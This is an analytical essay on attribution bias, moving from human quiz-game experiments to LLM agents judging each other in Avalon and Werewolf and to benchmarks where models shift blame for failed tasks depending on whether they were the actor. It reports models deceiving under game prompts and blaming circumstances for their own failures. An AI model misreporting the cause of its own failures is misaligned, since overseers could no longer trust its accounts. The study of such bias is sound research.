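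Sumpton and Gregson (1981) found that the effect was also narrower than Ross's account implies. Their participants rated the questioner above the answerer in general knowledge, as before, but gave the two almost identical ratings on subjects that the quiz had not covered. This fits a distinction Swann drew in 1984 between wanting to predict someone's behaviour everywhere and wanting to predict it only in the few situations in which you will meet them. An onlooker who thinks "she asks hard questions" can predict well what she will do as questioner next time, but would be wrong to treat this as a fact about how much she knows.

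### Whether onlookers notice the advantage

People may see that the questioner has an advantage and still not fully correct for it. Russell asked her viewers whether the quiz had been useful for judging the questioner. Of the 50 who believed that the questioner had written the questions, 27 found it useful, mostly because the questions were hard or ranged widely. The other 23 did not. Ten of them explained that the questioner had drawn on her own knowledge and that most people could produce ten difficult questions, which is close to how a fair onlooker would reason. Yet viewers who called the quiz useless still rated the questioner above the average of 50, at 59.16 when the answerer got four questions right and 70.50 when the answerer got six. Viewers who found it useful gave her higher ratings, 76.15 and 77.85.

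In 1984, Miller and colleagues found something similar with assigned essays. Of the readers who knew the writer had no choice, 63% said the essay was useless for judging the writer's real attitude, but the readers as a group still inferred one. These readers may have been trying to cooperate with the experimenter. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in 1982 that participants expect an experimenter to tell them only what is relevant, so a request for a rating implies that they have seen information useful for making it.

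Russell's form told viewers that they could refuse to answer any question, and 19 of the 100 declined to rate one or both of the women. Seventeen of these believed that the experimenter had supplied the questions, so viewers were willing to withhold a judgement when they thought they had no evidence. Nearly everyone who believed that the questioner had written the questions gave both ratings, which suggests that they saw her questions as evidence and were not just rating the women to be obliging.

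Walker, Christenfeld and Vul (2019), in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, judge the onlookers more favourably. They distinguish an onlooker who ignores the roles from one who allows for them but misjudges the size of the questioner's advantage. Suppose an onlooker expects an ordinary questioner to stump her partner on three questions in ten. If a questioner stumps hers on six, the onlooker can validly infer that she knows more than most, even though six is typical. In five studies, they found that onlookers' reasoning was consistent with unbiased inference and that their estimates of the advantage were surprisingly accurate.

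The second finding is hard to reconcile with the original ratings. Onlookers who estimated the advantage correctly would rate questioners and answerers equally on average, but the 1977 onlookers rated them very differently. The first finding is easier to accept. Russell's viewers changed their opinion of the questioner sharply depending on who had written the questions, so they were aware of how the game worked. They more likely misjudged what an ordinary person could do in ten minutes with a free choice of topics.

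### Applicants who fit the job, and applicants who do not

In an earlier experiment, observers had properly taken a role into account. Jones, Davis and Gergen (1961) had students listen to a recorded interview with a man applying to become either a submariner or an astronaut. The students heard that a submariner, who lives at close quarters with a crew, had to be friendly, cooperative and fond of company, while an astronaut had to be self-reliant and content to be alone. The applicant, who also knew the requirements, then described himself as one kind of person or the other.

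When the applicant's description of himself matched the job, listeners rated him near the middle of the scale and had little confidence in their ratings. They evidently reasoned that anyone who wanted the job would have said the same. When he described himself as unsuited to it, they believed him. They rated the would-be astronaut who loved company as very sociable and the would-be submariner who preferred solitude as very independent, and were much more confident in both ratings.

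Listeners in this design heard the same self-description from men in different roles, a comparison that the quiz game lacks. They inferred less about a man when his role explained his words, and this difference was in the direction that the probabilistic standard requires. How large it should have been depends on how many solitary men would claim to love company so that they could join a submarine crew.

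The listeners in the 1961 experiment showed that people can allow for a person's role when judging them. It is unclear how reliably people do this, especially since Colomy and Rhoades did not find the same difference in their own experiment.

### Why observers allow for one role and not the other

The listeners had heard the interviewer describe the ideal submariner, so they knew which answers to expect and had only to compare the applicant's words with that description. Nobody told the quiz onlookers what an average questioner's questions would sound like. To work it out, they had to think about all the questions the questioner did not ask because she could not have answered them. In terms of Gilbert and Malone's four steps, both audiences noticed the situation, but only the listeners were given an expectation of how most people would behave in it.

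Knowledge is also harder to fake than sociability. A shy man can say he loves parties, but nobody can write a question about a fact they have never come across. A hard question is therefore evidence that the questioner knows something. Onlookers go wrong when they treat ten well-chosen facts as a fair sample of everything she knows.

Habits from ordinary life may also contribute. Chen and colleagues (2014) call social roles a hybrid of dispositional and situational influences, and outside the laboratory few people are assigned their roles at random. Teachers and examiners usually know more than the people they question. Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, distinguishes an error, a departure from the correct answer to a laboratory problem, from a mistake about a real person in ordinary life. The same way of judging can produce an error in the laboratory and accurate opinions elsewhere.

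Russell's viewers, however, rated the questioner who read from the experimenter's list as average, which suggests that people don't simply respect whoever asks the questions. The ratings better fit Block and Funder's rule that people take an impressive performance as a sign of ability and make too little allowance for the performer having chosen the test.

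## Repeated Avalon games: one player, two descriptions

The students in the quiz game judged each other after a single quiz, whereas the language-model agents in Ellawela's study, published in April 2026, judged each other over repeated games. Five agents played 50 games of Avalon together, with new roles assigned at random each game, and each agent kept notes on the others from one game to the next. Ellawela found that the notes described the same player differently depending on which side it had been on, and that well-regarded players were picked for teams more often. Both results resemble errors that psychologists have found in people, but fair observers could have produced either one.

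### The game and the notes

A five-player game of Avalon has three good players and two evil ones. The evil players know each other. One good player, called Merlin, knows who the evil players are but has to hide it, and the other two good players know only their own side. The group attempts up to five missions. For each mission, a leader proposes a team of two or three players, and all five players discuss the proposal and vote on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly play success or failure cards, and a single failure card makes the mission fail. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and evil still wins if the guess is correct.

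Good players can play only success cards, so their skill makes no difference on a mission. A loyal leader choosing a team needs to know only whether each candidate is evil in the current game.

All five players ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, under names such as Alice, Bob and Eve. Whenever an evil player spoke, its prompt included the instruction "Remember to deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy." After each game, a prompt told the agents to write a brief observation about each other player's "playstyle or patterns". This wording covers what a player is like but not what its role required, so an agent that wrote "subtle" without mentioning the role may just have been following the prompt.

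### Counting the descriptions

Ellawela counted how often particular words appeared in these observations, starting from a list of 15 that included "straightforward", "subtle", "cautious" and "deceptive". The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when Bob had been good and never when Bob had been evil. They called Bob "subtle" 12 times when Bob had been good and 16 times when Bob had been evil.

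These totals need a correction, because every player is good more often than evil. Two players in five are evil, so over 50 games each player can expect to be evil in 20 and good in 30. Four other agents describe each player after each game, which makes about 80 descriptions of Bob as evil and 120 of Bob as good. Assuming that no description uses the same word twice, the rates are:

| Word used of Bob | Share of descriptions when good | Share when evil |
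|---|---|---|
| "Straightforward" | about 23% (27 of 120) | 0% (0 of 80) |
| "Subtle" | about 10% (12 of 120) | about 20% (16 of 80) |

Bob's two totals for "subtle" look similar but differ twofold after the correction. Ellawela also gives counts for Eve and Alice. The agents called Alice subtle in about 5% of descriptions when she was good and 4% when she was evil, so they were not using the word for evil play in general.

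The contrast in "subtle" depends on how many games each player spent on each side, which Ellawela does not report. In 50 random deals, a player could plausibly be evil anywhere from 13 to 27 times. If Bob was evil 27 times, the agents called Bob subtle in 15% of the descriptions as evil and 13% of those as good, which is hardly a difference. If Bob was evil only 13 times, the figures are 31% and 8%.

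The contrast in "straightforward" is more reliable, since zero uses is a rate of zero however many evil games there were. The 27 uses are still weaker evidence than 27 independent observations, because four agents describe the same game and may well agree about it. At worst, all 27 uses came from seven games, and the chance that Bob would be good in seven games picked at random is 0.6⁷, or about 3%. If the uses were spread over more games, coincidence is a much less plausible explanation. But 15 words and five players allow 75 such comparisons, and a few of those could look impressive by luck.

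Counting words also ignores how they are used. "Bob was anything but subtle" would add one to the total for "subtle". Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, which analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf, another hidden-role game, in which a few wolves try to pass as villagers. By a dictionary count, wolves used more emotionally intense language than villagers, but almost all of the difference came from the word *tai*, meaning "too". One wolf had used it to make an argument, calling two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". Removing the word from the dictionary reduced the difference from 0.139 matches per 100 words to 0.002.

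In Avalon, "subtle" may also describe players with something to hide, whichever side they are on. Ellawela's prompt for Merlin, a good player, includes the instruction "Subtly guide the team". Bob should have been Merlin in about a third of its games as a good player, which would account for some 40 of the 120 descriptions. If all 12 uses of "subtle" for the good Bob came from those games, the agents called Bob subtle more often as Merlin (30%) than as an evil player (20%). A player's duties within a side can affect how it talks. In the Werewolf games, a text classifier could tell good players with special powers from ordinary villagers on the same side 90% of the time, so Cui and colleagues used only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers in their main comparison.

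### Three explanations of the difference

The good Bob and the evil Bob behaved differently, so even perfect counts would not show that the agents judged identical conduct differently. Only the evil Bob had orders to deceive and the option to sabotage missions. The study resembles the quiz game in this respect.

The notes could differ because Bob's behaviour differed, because the writers knew Bob's role when they described that behaviour (hindsight), or because they blamed Bob's character for what the role explained (biased attribution). These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

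| Explanation | Descriptions by a reader who does not know the roles | Trust in Bob after an evil game, once the roles change |
|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour | Still differ between good and evil games | No lower than after a good game |
| Hindsight | Differ much less or not at all | No lower, unless the writers also misjudge Bob's character |
| Biased attribution | May differ or not, since the error lies in what the writer concludes | Lower than after a good game |

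Ellawela favours the explanation that players behave differently in each role, and suggests that the agents learn to recognise "distinct behavioral signatures for good versus evil play". The agents wrote their descriptions after seeing the players' roles, so "recognise" is a strong word here. Other studies do show, however, that agents behave differently in good and evil roles.

Three people familiar with Werewolf rated 392 statements for Cui and colleagues without knowing which player or model had produced them. On scales from 0 to 3, ordinary wolves scored higher than ordinary villagers for excessive defensive explanation (by 0.42), presenting themselves as reliable or fair (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and emotional emphasis (0.19). The raters were not shown the players' roles, so hindsight cannot explain these differences. They found no clear difference between wolves and villagers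 in how often they made confident claims on little evidence.

The same researchers then took 200 points in real games where a villager was about to speak, and had six models write the speech. At each point, the models saw the same public discussion whether the prompt made them an ordinary villager or a wolf told to talk like a villager. As wolves, they used more words expressing certainty and more intensifiers, though *tai* again accounted for the extra intensifiers. The role and the instructions changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. The experiment does show that changing only the prompt can change how a model talks.

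In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out each Avalon player's side from part of a public transcript. Training raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from about 55% to 78%. Most Avalon players are good, so calling everyone good would score about 60%, slightly more than the model scored before training. To reach 78%, the model must have used real clues in what the players said and did.

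That figure also suggests that knowing the roles probably affected which words the agents chose in Ellawela's notes. Suppose the agents had written about Bob without knowing the roles, had judged his side correctly 78% of the time, and had used "straightforward" only when they thought he was good. If they called the good Bob straightforward 27 times, they would also have called the evil Bob straightforward about five times, after games in which he fooled them. Ellawela counted no such cases. GPT-5.1 may be better at judging players' sides than the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, but evil teams won six of ten five-player games in another part of Ellawela's study, so they must have fooled their opponents fairly often.

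The agents were not necessarily wrong to let a player's revealed role change how they described that player. A player who secretly works against the group is not straightforward, however frank its remarks seemed, and an agent that learns the role can see what those remarks were for. Hindsight leads to error when an agent believes that the signs were visible all along. It might note that "Bob's hesitation gave Bob away" when nobody had found the hesitation suspicious during the game. It would then start the next game too confident that it could spot an evil Bob.

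People are prone to this mistake. Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1975 that people who had learned how an event turned out overestimated how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Recent language models do not consistently show the same tendency. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In another condition, the models learned what had happened but were told to ignore it and predict "from the situation alone". On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates for an outcome after learning it had happened, whereas Fischhoff's participants gave higher ones.

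Ellawela's agents were not told to set the roles aside, and that instruction can matter. When Jhang asked the same question without it, Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher and those of one Gemini version were 0.9 points higher. Estimating the chance of an everyday event also differs from describing a player whose lies have just been revealed. Jhang's results are a reason not to assume that models share the human hindsight bias, but they do not rule it out in the Avalon notes.

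The agents' attribution would be biased if they took behavior that Bob's assigned role required as a sign that Bob is sly by nature. The contrast between the two sets of descriptions is poor evidence of this, because a note reading "straightforward when good, subtle when evil" distinguishes Bob's role from Bob's character. If the agents did misjudge Bob's character, they should still describe Bob as sly when Bob no longer has the evil role.

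### Five copies of one model

The human experiments could rarely check an opinion about character against the truth. Ellawela's design comes close to allowing this, because all five players were the same model. At the start, Bob and Alice differed only in their names, so Bob was naturally no more inclined to deceive than Alice was.

By the probabilistic standard, an observer who knew this would assign all of P(disposition) to one character, that of GPT-5.1. Nothing Bob did could count in favour of a different character, because every alternative would start with a probability of zero and no evidence could raise it. The observer would have to explain Bob's conduct by its role, memory, name or place in the discussion, or by the randomness with which a model chooses its words. But the prompts that Ellawela prints do not tell the agents that they are copies of one another, so an agent that took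 Bob for a naturally subtle player might have been reasoning consistently from a false assumption, as some readers of the Castro essays may have done.

The notes do contain a difference between players that lasted across roles. In good and evil games combined, the agents called Bob subtle in 14% of descriptions and Alice in fewer than 5%. Both players ran on identical models, so only a few things could have caused this difference.

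Memory is the most likely cause, and it could work in two ways. The first is by changing how the agent plays. An agent that had written "I should hint more and accuse less" in a self-assessment might play more subtly from then on. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) describes ten agents that shared a single Llama 2 model and started with no personality or memories. As they moved around a grid, they exchanged different messages, stored different memories and began to act differently. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, measured the effect of memories by giving some agents the memories of others. Their simulated society had 50 agents, all running on one model but with different written personas. Over 20 pairs, the recipient's behaviour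 moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than when they swapped the personas instead.

It could thus have been accurate to call Bob a subtle player, even though his subtlety was stored in a text file of notes. The subtlety would count as a disposition, but one that would disappear if someone deleted or swapped the notes.

Memory could also change how the observers describe Bob without changing how Bob plays. An agent that called Bob subtle after the third game could reread that word before the fourth, and then look for subtlety or just repeat the word. A few chance uses early on could grow into a reputation without any difference in behavior, so 50 games with memory are not 50 independent tests of what Bob is like.

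A player's name can also affect the game. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games of a four-player version of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, with players called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana. Bob won 56.0% of games and Diana 53.8%, a small difference but larger than chance would explain. They suggest that models trust some names more than others. *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) found that a Werewolf agent's first name affected how much it changed other agents' decisions and their judgements of reliability. Agents named Kenneth shifted those judgements the most. Ellawela's Eve shares a name with the stock eavesdropper in cryptography textbooks, but nobody has tested whether that association makes other agents trust a player less.

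Speaking order had a larger effect than names in Costa and Vicente's games. Mafia players won 41% of games when they spoke last, compared with 35% overall, and the town's detective gained about seven points from the same position. Costa and Vicente drew the order at random, so it favoured nobody in the long run. An agent that always spoke last could seem naturally persuasive when its advantage came from its position.

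### Trust after a new deal

The notes affected team selection as well as the adjectives agents used. Ellawela counted 105 references to earlier games across the 50 games, about two per game, and found that players with high reputations received 45.6% more places on mission teams. Leaders often choose themselves, but the difference was still 38% when Ellawela excluded those choices.

On its face, this is better evidence of biased attribution than the descriptions are. Roles are dealt at random in each game, so a loyal leader without Merlin's knowledge knows only that two of the other four players are evil. That leader should start by giving each of them a 50% chance of being evil, whatever their records. If leaders preferred Alice because Alice had proved trustworthy in earlier games, they were treating loyalty as a personal trait when it was assigned at random.

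The simplest alternative explanation is luck in the assignment of roles. A player who was good in 35 games out of 50 would collect more favourable notes than one who was good in 25. It would also be picked for more teams, because Merlin tries to keep evil players off them and other good players sometimes identify evil players too. Reputation and team places would then rise together even if leaders never read the notes. Publishing the role counts, or comparing players only within games in which they were on the same side, would show how much of the 38% is due to role luck. Being picked more often could also improve a player's reputation, since going on more successful missions gives the others more opportunities to call it reliable.

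Leaders also need votes, because a proposed team goes ahead only if most players approve it. A leader who thinks reputations are worthless may therefore still pick a player whom the others trust. Evil leaders have the same incentive, and they already know who is loyal.

A player may also win places because it is easy to read, but only if its tells reveal guilt rather than innocence. Suppose that Alice gives herself away in 20% of her evil games and never seems guilty when good, while nobody can read Eve at all. In nine games out of ten, Alice shows no sign of guilt, and the chance that she is evil falls from 50% to 44%. A loyal leader choosing between the two should prefer Alice in those games. Now suppose instead that Alice's only tell is that she is frank in 20% of her good games and never in her evil ones. The leader can be sure of her in one game out of ten, but in the other nine her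 lack of frankness raises the chance that she is evil to 56%, so Eve is the better choice. In Bob's notes, "straightforward" described a sign of innocence like Alice's frankness. If leaders had used the word only in this way, it would have won Bob fewer places.

The agents' remarks suggest that they did not rely on past games uncritically. One said, "I am wary of repeating last game's mistake of over-trusting early success." This warning is about a type of evidence rather than any player's character, so it still applies after the roles change. It is also good advice, because evil players may let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. In a smaller comparison by Ellawela, with six games per condition, they did this 75% of the time when the agents reasoned at length and 36% of the time when the agents reasoned briefly.

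How strongly an early success suggests loyalty depends on those figures. If they are the chance that an evil player lets the first mission succeed, and evil players decide independently, then a two-player team's success lowers the chance that a given member is evil from 40% to 23% when evil players are impatient, but only to 35% when they are patient. The agent that warned against trusting early success was discounting a loyal-looking act, much as Jones, Davis and Gergen's listeners discounted the would-be submariner's claim to love company.

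If some unearned trust does carry over from game to game, an evil player with a good reputation might find it easier to turn the other players against a loyal one. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) examined how models that read Werewolf games changed their beliefs when one player accused another. The models generally became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. The effect was stronger when they already trusted the accuser, even if the accuser was on the wolves' side.

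### Other agents with long memories

Nobody appears to have repeated Ellawela's experiment, with GPT-5.1 or with a mixture of models. Some related studies show the effects of memory in other games, but none compares opinions of the same player in different roles.

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) found that agents playing Texas Hold'em gradually learned to predict their opponents and to reason about what those opponents thought of them, but only when they had persistent memory. Poker has no good or evil side, so secret orders cannot explain why an agent bets cautiously. *Poker Arena* (2026) seats different models at the same table, so lasting differences in play may reflect the models themselves. It hides opponents behind aliases to keep an agent from relying on what it has read about a particular model. In Ellawela's games, by contrast, the players were the same but had different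 names and roles.

The closest later study, *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), covers 7,416 games of Mafia among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. As in Ellawela's study, the agents learned all the roles after each game, carried notes forward, and received new roles at random for the next one. But the notes were about strategy, and the agents changed seats as well as roles, so a note about the player in seat five would have been useless later. The study therefore examines whether experience of roles helps, not the reputations of individuals.

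In the agents' first games with simultaneous public statements, 91% of citizens announced their role but only 30% of mafia members did, so whether a player announced a role was a strong clue to their side. First-day votes went to mafia members three times as often as random votes would have. Within two generations of notes, citizens had stopped announcing their role and the clue faded. When Huang and Xiao put old notes into new 16-player games, groups with sixty generations of notes were worse at finding the mafia than groups with none.

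Ellawela's results on memory weakly suggest the opposite. Averaged over tables of five to ten players, evil teams won 67% of games when the agents remembered earlier games and 80% when they did not. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only about ten games for each table size and condition. At five players, the table size used in the reputation experiment, evil teams won 60% of games with or without memory.

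The fading clue in Mafia suggests that a role-conditional reputation may also become less accurate over time. "Straightforward when good" might describe Bob correctly in the tenth game but mislead by the fortieth, if Bob has learned to sound straightforward when evil or stopped sounding so when good. Ellawela's agents kept adding to the same store of observations for 50 games, so a description could remain there after the player's role and behaviour had changed.

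## One failed task, judged by the agent that did it and by a reviewer

In the Avalon games, a player's conduct changed with its role, so it was hard to tell which of the two had altered its reputation. Studies of the actor-observer asymmetry avoid this problem by keeping the conduct fixed and changing only whether the judge is the actor or an observer.

Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1971 that actors tend to explain their behaviour by the situation, while observers tend to explain it by the actor's disposition. In an early test, Nisbett and three colleagues asked people which of two traits, such as energetic and relaxed, better described a person, or whether it depended on the situation. The results supported the hypothesis, and psychologists came to treat it as established.

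In 2006 Bertram Malle combined 170 tests of the hypothesis and found almost no asymmetry on average. After he corrected for possible publication bias, the average was zero. For decades, reviews and textbooks had cited a handful of supportive studies and left out many with null or opposite results.

The average concealed two opposite patterns. The asymmetry held for negative events but reversed for positive ones, where people credited their own character more than observers did. Together the two patterns look like a self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame circumstances for failures. A study of failures alone cannot separate this bias from a general difference between actors and observers.

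Later experiments found subtler differences in how people explain actions. People explaining their own act are more likely to give a reason for it ("I deleted the function because nothing used it"), while observers more often mention background factors such as personality or pressure. Such a reason is neither clearly internal nor clearly external, which matters for any study that makes the judge choose between the two.

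### Two hundred ambiguous failures

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, one of which concerned how actors and observers explain behaviour. For each bias, a model read two nearly identical descriptions of a management decision, in separate conversations, and answered each on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

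The benchmark's score for the strength of a bias is hard to interpret. It is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance. If one answer sits exactly on the reference value, the score is the same whether the other is one point away or five. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting a bias than at measuring its strength. The models it covered are also now old.

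*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (April 2026) examined the asymmetry in more detail. Its Ambiguous Failure Benchmark contains 200 short records of failed tasks in ten fields, including coding, translation and customer service. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write the records and told it to leave the cause of each failure open. In half of the records, a person gives an agent a task, and in the other half, a planning agent instructs an executing agent.

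In one record, an agent asks another to "clean up the code" in a file full of unused functions. The second agent deletes 12 lines and reports that it has finished, but doesn't update any tests. The request may have been too vague, or perhaps the second agent should have asked for clarification before deleting anything.

Each model judged every record twice. In one prompt it read that it had done the work itself, and in the other that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault of the agent that did the work, and an external one, such as vague instructions. In a standard flip, the model blames circumstances when it is the actor and the agent when it is the reviewer. A reversed flip goes the other way. The results, as percentages of the 100 records of each kind, were:

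| Model | Standard flip, human-agent | Reversed flip, human-agent | Agent blamed both times, human-agent | Standard flip, agent-agent | Reversed flip, agent-agent | Agent blamed both times, agent-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 23 | 5 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 31 | 8 | 31 |
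| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 25 | 4 | 28 |

Standard flips outnumber reversed ones in every row, which matches the human asymmetry for negative events. The researchers conclude that more capable models show the asymmetry less, citing GPT-5.1's 5% on the human-agent records. But GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both positions in 94 of those 100 records, which left few answers to change. Its judgements were more evenly divided on the agent-agent records, and there it had as many standard flips as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

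The researchers suggest that the 94% reflects a tendency of models to side with the human user, and they say the pattern needs more investigation. It may also reflect how they produced the records. They asked GPT-5.1 to write human-agent records in which the user leaves out a constraint that "seems obvious to a human" and the agent misses it. If the constraint is obvious, blaming the agent is reasonable, and the records are less ambiguous than the researchers intended. Each of the six models blamed the agent from both positions in more than half of these records. GPT-5.1 did so most often, perhaps because it had written the records itself, following those instructions.

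### How much of the difference comes from the role

A model may change its answer just because someone asks again. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer on each record four times out of five. If it judged every record twice in the same role, it would contradict itself on 32% of them, about as often as GPT-5 changed its answer on the agent-agent records. The total number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of the role's effect.

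However, random changes would go in both directions equally often, so an imbalance between standard and reversed flips can indicate that the role matters. GPT-5 had 23 standard flips and 10 reversed ones on the agent-agent records. If the role made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 4%. For GPT-5.1's split of 5 to 1 on the human-agent records, the probability is 22%, so that split is no evidence of an asymmetry. In each of the other ten comparisons, this probability is below 1%.

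Subtracting the reversed flips from the standard ones shows how much more often the model blamed the agent as a reviewer than as the executor. GPT-5 blamed the executing agent in 56% of the agent-agent records as a reviewer and in 43% as the executor, a difference of 13 points. This difference estimates the role's average effect better than the 23% in the table, but with only 100 records the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. For GPT-5.1, the difference is 20 points on the agent-agent records and 4 on the human-agent ones.

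The researchers do not report how often each model changed its answer when it judged a record twice from the same position. Reversed flips give only a rough estimate of that rate, because a strong role effect would by itself make them rare. Asking each model to judge the same record repeatedly from each position would measure it directly.

In the coding example, the prompts were neutral and stated only whether the work was the model's own. For the human-agent records, the prompts also gave the model different jobs. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write a separate pair of prompts for each record, one for a helpful assistant and one for a quality-assurance reviewer. The reviewer's job is to find faults in the agent's work, and it isn't asked to assess the user's request. Some of the extra blame may therefore come from the job rather than from being an observer.

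The model judged itself when prompted as the actor and an unknown agent when prompted as the reviewer, so the comparison is partly a test of how the judged agent is labelled. A capable model might reasonably expect to make fewer mistakes than an unknown agent, and so start out assuming it was less likely to be at fault. If that explains the difference, the weakest models should show the smallest one. But Qwen3-4B, the smallest open-weight model in the comparison, showed differences of 25 and 26 points, the largest in both sets.

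Human actors often know things that observers do not, such as their own intentions. Questioners in the quiz game knew which subjects they had avoided. The models had no such extra information, because they were given the same record in both roles and had not done the work themselves. If the prompts had differed only in point of view, a fair judge would have given the same answer both times.

A flip does not show which of the two answers was wrong, because the records have no true cause. It may also reflect only a small change of opinion. On a truly ambiguous record, a fair judge would put the chance of an internal cause close to 50%. A model that put it at 49% as the actor and 51% as the reviewer would give opposite answers when forced to choose. Ambiguous records make such small effects easy to detect, but the same effects might change few verdicts on failures with a clearer cause. Asking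 the model for a probability in each role would show how far its opinion had moved.

The answers are also about the cause of a single failure, not the agent's general character. An asymmetry in blame would affect reputations only if agents stored their verdicts and used them later, and this benchmark does not test whether they do.

### Failures with a known cause

To find out which judgements were wrong, the researchers used tasks with two stages. First, a retrieval system looks for the evidence needed to answer a question. Then a language model uses whatever the system found to write a short program that produces the answer. Questions about financial reports came from a dataset called FinQA, and questions that required a database query came from one called Spider. Both datasets include the correct answers and the evidence needed to reach them.

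The researchers used this information to label each attempt. If necessary evidence was missing, they labeled the cause external, since the second stage could not have solved the problem without it. If the evidence was complete but the answer was wrong, they labeled the cause internal. A third label covered correct answers based on complete evidence.

The labels are clear but simplify some cases. A model that lacks a figure it needs can report the gap or invent a number. Both count as external failures, although inventing a number also reflects badly on the model. As with Gilbert and Malone's golf ball, one event can have both kinds of cause.

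To compare roles on these tasks, the researchers prompted each model to be either a defensive executor or a critical observer. The difference between a model's answers in the two roles therefore partly measures how well it follows instructions, since a model told to be defensive is expected to make excuses. The results show whether a model can still find the true cause when its role pushes it towards a particular answer, but they cannot show that models become defensive merely because they are judging their own work.

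Most of the models did badly. GLM-4.6 labeled 43.1% of the financial cases correctly and changed its answer between roles on 52.7% of them. QwQ-32B was right on 54.9% and changed its answer on 18.1%. Judging in both roles hardly helped QwQ-32B, which scored 53.1% in a single role, and GLM-4.6 did slightly worse with two roles than with one.

### Training a judge to set its role aside

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reach the same verdict from either role. They call the result ReTAS, for "Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis", after a three-part scheme that they take from the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte. The training had four steps:

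1. An older model, Qwen-2.5-7B, attempted thousands of financial and database questions, and the researchers labelled each attempt as above.
2. GPT-5.1 wrote two pieces of reasoning about each attempt, one as a defensive executor and one as a critical reviewer. Each piece began with a reaction typical of the role (the thesis), checked that reaction against the evidence (the antithesis), and ended with a verdict and a next step, such as searching again (the synthesis).
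3. Qwen3-4B learned to imitate these pieces of reasoning.
4. Qwen3-4B practised on the questions by reinforcement learning. It wrote eight responses to each one, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, made it more likely to produce responses like those that had scored above the group's average.

The score in the last step was:

R = R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃

Here R₁ rewards the three-part format, R₂ rewards a correct verdict on the cause, and R₃ rewards a correct answer to the original question. No term compares the two roles directly, so the model becomes more consistent only to the extent that it learns to find the true cause in both roles.

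GPT-5.1 had access to the true cause when it wrote the examples. When evidence was missing, its instructions for the reviewer were to first assume the executor was incompetent, then notice the gap "as if you just spotted the inconsistency", and finally clear the executor. The examples therefore trained Qwen3-4B to reconsider its first judgment, but they did not show a judge finding the cause for itself.

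The percentages below compare the finished model with the alternatives. Except for ReTAS and the version that only imitated the examples, the models had no special training:

| Judge | Correct cause, financial | Standard flips, financial | Correct cause, database | Standard flips, database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 43.1 | 24.8 | 34.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.9 | 13.5 | 55.6 | 10.4 |
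| QwQ-32B | 54.9 | 14.7 | 34.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 22.7 | 35.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason in three parts | 57.6 | 14.1 | 45.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitation only | 67.7 | 12.4 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
| ReTAS | 71.2 | 5.4 | 61.4 | 10.2 |

On the financial questions, training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.0% to 71.2% and cut its standard flips from 22.7% to 5.4%. The trained model still changed its verdict in either direction in 12.4% of cases. Prompting for the three-part reasoning produced some of the improvement without training.

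On the database questions, ReTAS's 61.4% accuracy is lower than the 65% a judge would get by always replying "no error", since 672 of the 1,034 test cases were correct answers. If the accuracy figures cover only the failed attempts, a judge that always blamed the model would score 77%. On the financial questions, ReTAS scores 71.2% and beats both of these strategies. Always replying "no error" would score 34%, and always blaming the model would score 42% on all cases or 64% on the failed attempts. A judge that always gives the same verdict never flips, so a low flip rate means little without good accuracy.

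Most of the gain in accuracy came from imitating the examples. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing on the database questions. But the reward for correct verdicts seems to have mattered. Without it, standard flips on those questions rose to 27.2%, more than before any training, even though the model still earned rewards for correct answers. Removing the reward for correct answers also raised standard flips, to 22.8%, which is harder to explain. The study gives one figure for each version, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs.

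The effect of training on the financial questions also carried over to the ambiguous records, which were not part of the training. The model's standard flips on the agent-agent records fell from 29% to 11%, and it blamed the agent less often on the human-agent records. The researchers count the second change as an improvement too, but without a true cause, blaming the agent less is not necessarily more accurate.

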